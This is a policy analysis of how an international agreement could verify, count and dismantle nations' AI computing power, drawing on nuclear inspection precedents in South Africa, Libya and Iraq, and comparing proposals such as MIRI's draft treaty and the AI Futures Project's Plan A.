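Training an AI model takes chips, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects, so Harack and colleagues consider them the easiest of the three to control. The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium for similar reasons. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the materials' rarity and radioactivity make them unusually easy to track.

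Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, but they come from very few places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced chips in 2023. Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

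Large data centers are also conspicuous. In mid-2026 the largest one known to Epoch AI had the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips and drew about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### From factory records to whistleblowers

The checks would start at the chip factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry to which chipmakers would report how many chips they made, of what kind, and who bought them. This would give inspectors a total number of chips before any country made a declaration. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests testing the chipmakers' honesty with random inspections for production lines making unregistered chips. It also suggests tracking some of the machines that chip factories need, which would make a secret factory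 harder to equip.

Each chip would then get a unique number and a record of everyone who had held it. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects this to make companies watch their customers more carefully. Data center operators would also file inventories. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) models these on the itemized lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives, and would keep them confidential, as the IAEA does with its lists. She considers the idea sound but unlikely to be adopted soon, because no international body has the power to demand such inventories.

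Inspectors would test the register through site visits, and they would not have to check every chip. If 1 percent of the registered chips were missing from their recorded places, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. This is a strong check on the register's correctness, but it cannot detect chips that were never registered, because the sample is drawn only from the register.

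Between visits, inspectors could check chips' locations remotely. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research center that compared the available methods. Only physical inspection and timing a chip's reply to a trusted server met CSET's standards for security and accuracy. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. CSET found the timing method more cost-effective, though with serious limitations. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a middleman with ties to China.

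Inspectors would need other evidence to find undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, news reports, social media posts, and the records of companies that supply data centers with specialized equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses only satellite images and building permits, and it covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more.

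These methods work best on big buildings. At the 1.1-gigawatt site's ratio of electricity to computing power, 200,000 H100s would draw about 300 megawatts, which would be hard to hide in one place. If the chips were spread over 100 sites, each site would draw about 3 megawatts, as many ordinary industrial sites do. Splitting a training run this way slows it down, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that the slowdown will become small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects cheats to split up their chips this way, and therefore favors tracking chips over searching for buildings.

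People are the last source of evidence. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret program (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its methods. A hidden training project would need electricians, buyers and researchers, any of whom might talk, and inspectors could interview them and compare their accounts. But about 1,000 people worked on South Africa's bombs over the years, and the government still chose when to reveal the program.

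No single check would be enough to show that a country had declared all its AI computing power. Krawec describes how the IAEA evaluates a state by comparing what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information, including public sources and tips from other governments. To go undetected, a false declaration has to be consistent with all three.

Analysts have already found signs of possible chip smuggling in trade records, without needing China's permission. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is a lead to follow up rather than proof, because customs offices can classify the same goods differently.

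### A balance for chips

The uranium-235 balance that inspectors tried in South Africa has a simple equivalent for a country's chips:

made + imported − exported − scrapped = on hand

Suppose a country reports that it made 100,000 chips, imported 2.4 million, exported 200,000 and scrapped 300,000. It should have 2 million left, and if inspectors count 2 million, the account balances. The account would also balance if the country had scrapped only 100,000 chips and hidden the other 200,000.

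By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s worldwide, according to *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026). (A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.) Counting the world's chips is simpler than counting one country's because imports and exports cancel out, but a 1% error would still be the equivalent of 202,000 H100s.

The largest training run that Epoch could put a figure on by mid-2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, using 8-bit numbers. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, a plausible figure for training, the missing 1 percent could repeat the run in:

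5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (202,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days

Newer models have probably taken more. A rough estimate for Anthropic's Mythos, from the discussion of the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, is about 10²⁷ operations. The missing chips could perform that many in a little over two months.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Applying those shares to the 2025 total gives approximate national figures:

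| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 1 percent | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20.2 million | 202,000 | 36 days |
| United States | 14.5 million | 145,000 | 50 days |
| China | 2 million | 20,000 | About a year |

The same percentage error would therefore let the United States hide seven times as much computing power as China. An agreement would need a limit set as a number of chips, much as the IAEA's significant quantity is a fixed amount, not a share of a country's stock. A hidden cluster could also train one model after another until its chips wore out, whereas a bomb's worth of hidden HEU makes only one bomb.

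The task gets harder as the stock grows. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate through 2026, the world will have more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and 200,000 will be only 0.4 percent of them.

Outsiders' figures are far less precise than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for most of its estimates, with the top about twice the bottom, and makes no explicit allowance for scrapped chips. The manufacturers' own records would be much better because manufacturers know what they shipped, though they know less about where the chips went afterwards.

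### Where chips are easier and harder to track than uranium

Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so two inspectors who count the same rack should get the same answer. This avoids the kind of measurement error that spoiled South Africa's uranium balance. The records are also recent, because most of the world's AI computing power is less than two years old. In South Africa, the IAEA had to reconstruct fifteen years of production at the Y Plant.

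Smuggling is the largest known gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That would be about a third of China's total, and an account based only on legal imports and domestic production would miss it. The estimate has a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The difference between the two ends of that range is more than six clusters of 200,000 H100-equivalents each.

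One case in the same report resembles UNSCOM's material balances. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, in storage, or at a site Nvidia did not see. As with Iraq's 50 missing warheads, the gap is the most that could have been diverted, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none were.

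A register would have helped, because investigators could have looked for 50,000 specific serial numbers. But smugglers can separate chips from their paperwork, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user.

Renting creates a different problem, because a country can use chips that are not on its territory. The sum therefore needs two more terms:

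available computing power = on hand + rented abroad − rented to foreigners

In August 2026 an American agency was studying how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). By November the United States had restricted the practice (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Renting is normal in the industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Inspectors would have to ask the cloud companies who their customers were, and a customer might be a front for somebody else.

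Model weights and code are even harder to account for, because a complete copy fits on a few drives and, as with Libya's centrifuge drawings, nobody can prove that no other copies exist. Weights are useless without chips to run them, so a good chip count would limit how widely a country could use a hidden model. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a count accurate enough to rule out secret training could easily miss the chips needed to run one.

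Chips also have mostly legitimate uses. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian purpose, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding the chips would show only whether the declaration was complete. Inspectors would still have to establish what the chips were being used for, as they did with Iraq's fermenters and machine tools.

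### Rules on records, scrapping and late disclosure

South Africa's operating logs were convincing partly because the operators wrote them years before anyone planned to inspect the plant. This is a reason to start collecting records of AI computing power now, before there is an agreement to violate. Manufacturers could record the serial number and first buyer of every advanced chip. Krawec recommends a public database of company announcements, shipping records, patents and news, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. Independent researchers could build it without any government's consent, and Epoch's databases already cover some of this information.

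Baker likewise advises governments to build a limited verification system early and fill its gaps when they have the political will. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA system that replaced the one Iraq evaded has no known major failure. That record is encouraging, but some violations may remain undiscovered.

The number of scrapped chips would be the easiest figure in the balance to falsify, and even an honest figure would be hard to prove, as Iraq found after secretly destroying weapons in 1991. An agreement could avoid this problem by counting every chip as on hand until an inspector had watched its destruction. Because companies regularly replace hardware, they would need to store old chips under seal and have inspectors destroy them in batches. The same rule should cover purchase records and the logs of past training runs, since inspectors would need them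 to check everything else.

An agreement also needs a way for a country to correct its declaration. Iraq's leaders feared that each new admission would count against them, whereas Libya reported its stray container of centrifuge parts without penalty. A country with millions of chips will make honest mistakes, and some of its companies may have hidden purchases from their own government. The agreement could allow corrections without penalty for a set period, and afterwards treat chips the country reports itself far more leniently than chips inspectors find. American export officials already treat companies more leniently when they disclose violations voluntarily, and use these disclosures as one source of leads on smuggling.

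Leniency might tempt a country to hide chips and confess only when inspectors were about to find them. UNSCOM discovered this risk when it let Iraq keep equipment whose history Iraq had concealed. The temptation would be weaker if leniency ended once inspectors had asked about a particular site or shipment, and if the country had to explain where the chips had been and what they had computed.

### Would a superpower let inspectors in?

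Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war, and South Africa invited them. The United States and China would probably not let foreign inspectors enter any building they chose at any time, least of all to look at technology that both countries consider vital to their security. Recent history supports this. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological weapons ban because it feared that verification would expose companies' secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments tend not to request challenge inspections of a state with a powerful patron.

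Yet superpowers have accepted surprisingly intrusive verification. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which Baker considers at least as sensitive as the location of a data center. Under the START I treaty, they also shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out. China already hosts IAEA inspections at civilian nuclear sites, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*.

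Most of these precedents involve sites that the host had declared. They are therefore better evidence that superpowers would let inspectors check a declaration than that they would let inspectors search for what it omitted. START I came closer to allowing such searches, since it permitted some short-notice inspections of suspicious activity.

Another reply is that inspectors could learn what they need without seeing secrets. They could count chips without reading what is on them. Harack and colleagues propose checking what the chips compute with special-purpose monitoring devices in data centers and a separate facility that both sides have examined and trust to analyse the results in confidence. Nobody has built such a system at scale, and it would cover only the data centers where the devices were installed.

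Some checks need no access. The Uppsala researchers looked at 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses that forbade interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors, and seven that forbade hiding things from them. All were in treaties between two parties. A similar clause in an agreement between the United States and China could forbid disguising a data center's power lines or cooling equipment. Because governments are reluctant to accuse each other, the researchers also suggest that an unexplained anomaly, such as a jump in power use, should automatically trigger an inspection.

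Countries would also need a reason to join. The draft agreement on superintelligence would let members keep using their AI chips for permitted purposes as long as inspectors could supervise the chips. That is better than anything Iraq was offered, but the offer would persuade a superpower only if that country expected to lose its chips or its safety by staying out.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that, for now, the United States and China will build up several loose arrangements, such as technical exchanges between experts, rather than sign a single arms control treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by American, Chinese and other researchers, concludes that verification methods vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

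If inspectors could not search freely, their confidence would depend mainly on chipmakers' records, satellites and informants. They might be able to rule out a secret data center with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they could not rule out the same number spread across a hundred ordinary-looking buildings unless the register had been running since before the chips were sold.

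## How long would it take to rebuild a dismantled AI program?

Dismantling a frontier AI program could set a country back by anywhere from a few weeks to more than ten years, depending on which parts it gave up. As in the weapons cases, rebuilding takes as long as replacing the slowest missing part. To be comparable, these estimates assume the country wants to train another model the size of xAI's Grok 4. With 100,000 to 200,000 working H100 chips, the training itself would take one to three months.

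| Part | Destruction | Removal | Rendering harmless | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Crush them | Ship them abroad | Make them stop without regular permission from outside | About 6 months |
| Data centers and power | Demolish them | Not practical | Disconnect the power | 4 months to 3.6 years |
| Chip factories | Scrap the machines | Ship the machines abroad | Convert them to other chips | 2 to 5 years |
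| Model weights | Delete every copy | Hand over the only copy | Encrypt them and give away the key | None if a copy survives, otherwise 1 to 3 months |
| Training methods and code | Delete unpublished code | Not practical | Ban their use | Little or none if published |
| Staff | Does not apply | Does not apply | Move them to other work | Uncertain |

### Chips, data centers and power

Inspectors could destroy chips as easily as they destroyed centrifuges, but a country with willing suppliers could soon buy more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait for tens of thousands of chips at about half a year, much of which is probably time in a queue. In 2025 the world's stock of AI chips grew by the equivalent of about 37,000 H100s a day. At that rate, chipmakers could replace 200,000 destroyed chips in less than a week if they served that country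 first.

Data centers usually take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips typically takes one to two years to build, although xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. For bigger sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that companies took or expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt of power after starting construction.

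Leaving the buildings standing would save much of this time. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for installing the racks and the network. A country that lost its chips but kept its buildings could therefore refit the buildings in about five months, roughly during the wait for new chips.

Inspectors could also disconnect the power, as the IAEA partly did at Iraq's enrichment plants. A large new power plant takes two to three years to build, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that companies can build gas plants fairly quickly, and several big data centers already rely on them. Reconnecting an existing supply would be even faster.

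### Chips sent abroad or kept under seal

Libya had bought its centrifuges and had little hope of replacing them after investigators exposed the seller. A country that shipped its AI chips abroad would be in a similar position only if it could not make its own and exporters refused to sell it more.

China would not depend entirely on foreign suppliers to rebuild, because it also makes AI chips at home. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, has argued that China's imports and domestic production together gave it enough chips for the world's largest training cluster. The United States would depend more on foreign suppliers. Its companies design most of the leading chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. If Taiwan and the Netherlands refused to resupply a country that broke the agreement, removing that country's chips would set it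 back, even if it were a superpower.

Libya could not run its centrifuges once they were in Tennessee, but the owner of a chip moved to a foreign data center can keep using it over the internet until the host cuts the connection. Removing the chips therefore works only if the host controls remote access to them as well as the building.

Idle chips under seal are more like the uranium that South Africa kept. A state that keeps either one can skip the slowest step of a rebuild, and inspectors can see if a seal has been broken. Unlike enriched uranium, which stays usable for centuries, chips lose value as faster ones appear. But inspectors would have much less warning with sealed chips. South Africa would have needed perhaps a year to turn its uranium into a crude device, whereas 200,000 sealed H100s in a working data center could repeat Grok 4's training in 36 days.

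*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let most chips keep running existing AI models under inspection, much as South Africa kept using the uranium from its bombs. This preserves the benefits of today's AI, but it also allows the fastest rebuild, because the data centers stay maintained and their operators stay in practice.

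### Chip factories

Only the loss of chip factories would reliably add years to the rebuilding time. Epoch AI estimates that a cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build from scratch, and that an existing one takes about two years to upgrade substantially because the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

Like Iraq's machine tools, these factories are dual-use. MIRI concedes in its draft that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so destroying every factory that could make AI chips would also cut off chips for ordinary electronics. Inspectors could instead let the factories make other products and check their output. A country that expelled the inspectors would only have to change what its factories made, which would presumably take months.

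Combining the parts gives a rough rebuild time for each depth of dismantlement, including the final training run:

| What the country gives up | Slowest step | Rough rebuild time |
|---|---|---|
| The use of its chips, which stay in place under seal | Training | 1 to 3 months |
| Its chips | Buying new ones | 7 to 9 months |
| Its chips and data centers | Construction | 1 to 2 years, or about 7 months at record speed |
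| Its chips, data centers and all access to chip factories | Building a factory | 5 to more than 10 years |

The estimates in the second and third rows depend on the country being able to buy chips, and those in every row depend on it still having its staff. The upper figure in the last row comes from MIRI's draft, which says that a country might need a decade or more if the whole supply chain were gone. That is similar to the 6 to 15 years Libya might have needed to build a bomb after deciding to restart its program.

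### Weights, methods and people

Deleting model weights resembles Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons, since in both cases the state cannot prove that it kept nothing. Iraq could have avoided the problem by letting inspectors watch, but inspectors who watched a company delete its weights would not know whether someone had already copied them. Iraq's destroyed warheads also left fragments that inspectors could dig up and count, and a deleted file may leave nothing comparable.

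If a country deleted every copy of a model, it would have to train a replacement, which is quick if it still has the chips. If a copy survived, the country could use it without a new training run, or train it further instead of starting from scratch. Because of this risk, MIRI's draft sets the limit for further training of existing models at a tenth of the limit for new ones.

Nobody can recall weights that a company has already published. When the United States first restricted exports of model weights, it exempted these open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Anyone drafting an agreement therefore has to assume that every country has the best open-weight model available at the time.

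Training methods would be hard to eliminate, because researchers have published many of them and remember others. Practical skill is easier to lose. Iraq's centrifuge group had largely broken up twelve years after the program ended, and AI engineers who moved to other work would also get out of practice. By the draft treaty's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. Governments could interview many of them, but they far outnumber the roughly 1,000 people who ever worked on South Africa's bombs.

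Unlike the weapons in all three programs, AI models can replace some of this lost skill, because an old model can write the code for training a new one. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, starts from a report that people at the AI company Anthropic added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024 (Kwa 2026). He calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could accomplish, though some of his colleagues disagree. If he is right, a country that had kept its models could rebuild with a much smaller team.

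### What shortens the rebuild while an agreement lasts

The times in the tables apply to a country that restarts soon after dismantlement. If research continues in the meantime, a later restart will take less computing power. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

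The draft's own limits show how much this matters. It would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities and would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The draft rates an H100 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, using 16-bit numbers. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, a banned run on 16 of them would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds, or 5 years

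Few cheats would wait that long. But if efficiency tripled every year, after two years they could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing, in less than seven months. With the sealed chips, the time would fall from 36 days to four. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips, and would enforce the restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If the research restrictions failed, inspectors would have to keep lowering the number of chips that people could own unmonitored, until it reached the level of home computers.

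AI is also speeding up AI research. METR had staff inside Anthropic with access to internal data from August to October 2026, and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, by the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI.

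*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

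Faster research would shorten a rebuild most for a country that still had its chips, and much less for one that had to construct buildings or wait for a chip factory. Faster research also makes it hard to recognize the right moment for an agreement. MIRI wants to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion Anthropic had not drawn in its own report.

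Growing stocks of chips have a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI while the computing power in each keeps doubling every six months. One is six months behind the other. If it starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it can learn less and less from the leader as the gap closes. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. While both comply, an observer comparing the two countries' models would see no change in the gap. The numbers are illustrative, but the catch-up time falls because computing power grows, so an agreement that also stopped chip production would remove this particular problem.

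### How deep should dismantlement go?

MIRI's draft agreement would mostly consolidate chips rather than dismantle them. MIRI acknowledges that keeping the chips might let a country break out too quickly for others to react, but accepts that risk to get an agreement that governments might sign. The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes eliminating advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and argues that this avoids a choice between pervasive surveillance and letting dangerous AI spread.

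Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, takes almost the opposite approach. The United States and China would slow progress in AI methods but keep building data centers, and would arrange in advance to destroy the new ones if the deal collapsed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of its co-authors, explains that American data centers would be in Mongolia, near China, and Chinese ones in Canada, near the United States, so neither country could easily defend its own. Each would also keep a smaller reserve in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal.

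The same post argues that a complete shutdown would be worse than Plan A because safety researchers need capable models to study and chips are easier to guard than ideas. It cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, so a long halt might end before anyone had made AI safer. It puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent under a well-run Plan A, 50 percent under a crude ten-year cap on computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and they compare the best version of Plan A with a crude version of a pause.

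The risk that a deal will break down is also a reason for deep dismantlement. If a deal is as likely to fail as not, it matters a great deal whether the parties could resume their AI programs within a month or would first have to spend five years building factories.

Hidden chips are a stronger objection to deep dismantlement. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The other 1.5 percent of the 2025 stock would be about 300,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in 24 days if one country held them all. That country would have a monopoly if everyone else had destroyed their chips, but only a small advantage if everyone still had millions. Deep dismantlement therefore needs a more accurate count than a deal that leaves both sides with large, visible stocks.

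The later Plan A broke down, the faster AI progress could run away, because computing power would have kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that it would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. At that rate, progress after a breakdown in 2033 would be 25 times faster than after one at the start. After a breakdown in 2040 it would be roughly 600 times faster, so a year's progress could take less than a day.

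Forethought also doubts that the threatened destruction would happen. A side that cheated could copy its AI's weights elsewhere before its data centers were destroyed. To prevent a quick rebuild, the other side would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. It would lose its own in return. A government that hesitated for a few days might be too late. Forethought tentatively prefers to stop building chips first and let methods improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to scrap them. The drawback is that secret projects can steal better methods more easily than data centers.

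Of these proposals, an early limit on the number of chips has the clearest support from the weapons cases. Iraq rebuilt most where inspectors had let it keep the most, and none of the three countries had to destroy something its whole economy depended on.

### What two equal rivals would need

The governments that pressed South Africa, Libya and Iraq to disarm did not have to give up anything similar themselves. Two rivals would have to dismantle together, in matched steps small enough that neither gained much by stopping halfway. They would also need similar rebuild times, because a country that cheats gets a head start of:

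detection delay + rival's rebuild time − its own rebuild time

Suppose two countries would each need 30 months to rebuild, and each would discover the other's cheating after six months. The cheating country would have a six-month head start, but its rival would still have 24 months to apply pressure or catch up. If rebuilding took only two months, the head start would still be six months, but the cheating country would finish four months before its rival noticed. If one country could rebuild a year faster than the other, it would gain another year. Two countries with the same number of chips might still have different rebuild times, since one might have more factories or build power plants faster. Inspectors in South Africa, Libya and Iraq never had to balance two programs in this way.

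Gan finds that closely matched rivals need much more monitoring. In his model, a country six months behind the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are also equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement can work only if a short lead is not decisive. With the costs he assumes, an agreement can last about a year if gaining a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed work, but it cannot start if gaining that lead takes six. Halving the cost of monitoring would make some of the unworkable agreements possible.

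A rival must also be willing to respond to cheating. Gan assumes that a country that catches the other cheating will restart its own program. But when he uses the AI Futures Project's high estimate of the danger, a race would probably end in catastrophe, so the leader would at first rather stay paused. Because the potential cheat knows this, the threat of a restart does not deter it. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research. None of the three weapons cases had this problem, because the United States could impose sanctions or invade without endangering itself in the same way.

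Someone would also have to decide whether a violation had occurred. The Security Council did this for Iraq. MIRI's draft gives the role to a council, initially made up of the United States and China, that would approve challenge inspections by consensus. This seems to let either country block an inspection of itself, although each could still use its own satellites and spies. *AI 2040*, a critique named after the scenario in which Plan A appears, similarly objects that Plan A covers in detail how each side could destroy the other's chips but includes almost nothing about how they would make decisions together.

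Good inspections would also not settle who stays ahead. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would not accept a deal that let China catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Plan A's cold storage illustrates the difficulty. By Forethought's figures, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if the deal collapsed and both countries fell back on their reserves. China would therefore lose much more from a collapse, whoever caused it.

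Finally, both countries would want a legal way out. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, so that members can resume work before an outsider that has just acquired enough chips can overtake them. Four months is shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Two rivals with chips under seal could both restart within that time, but a country planning to cheat would have no reason to give notice.
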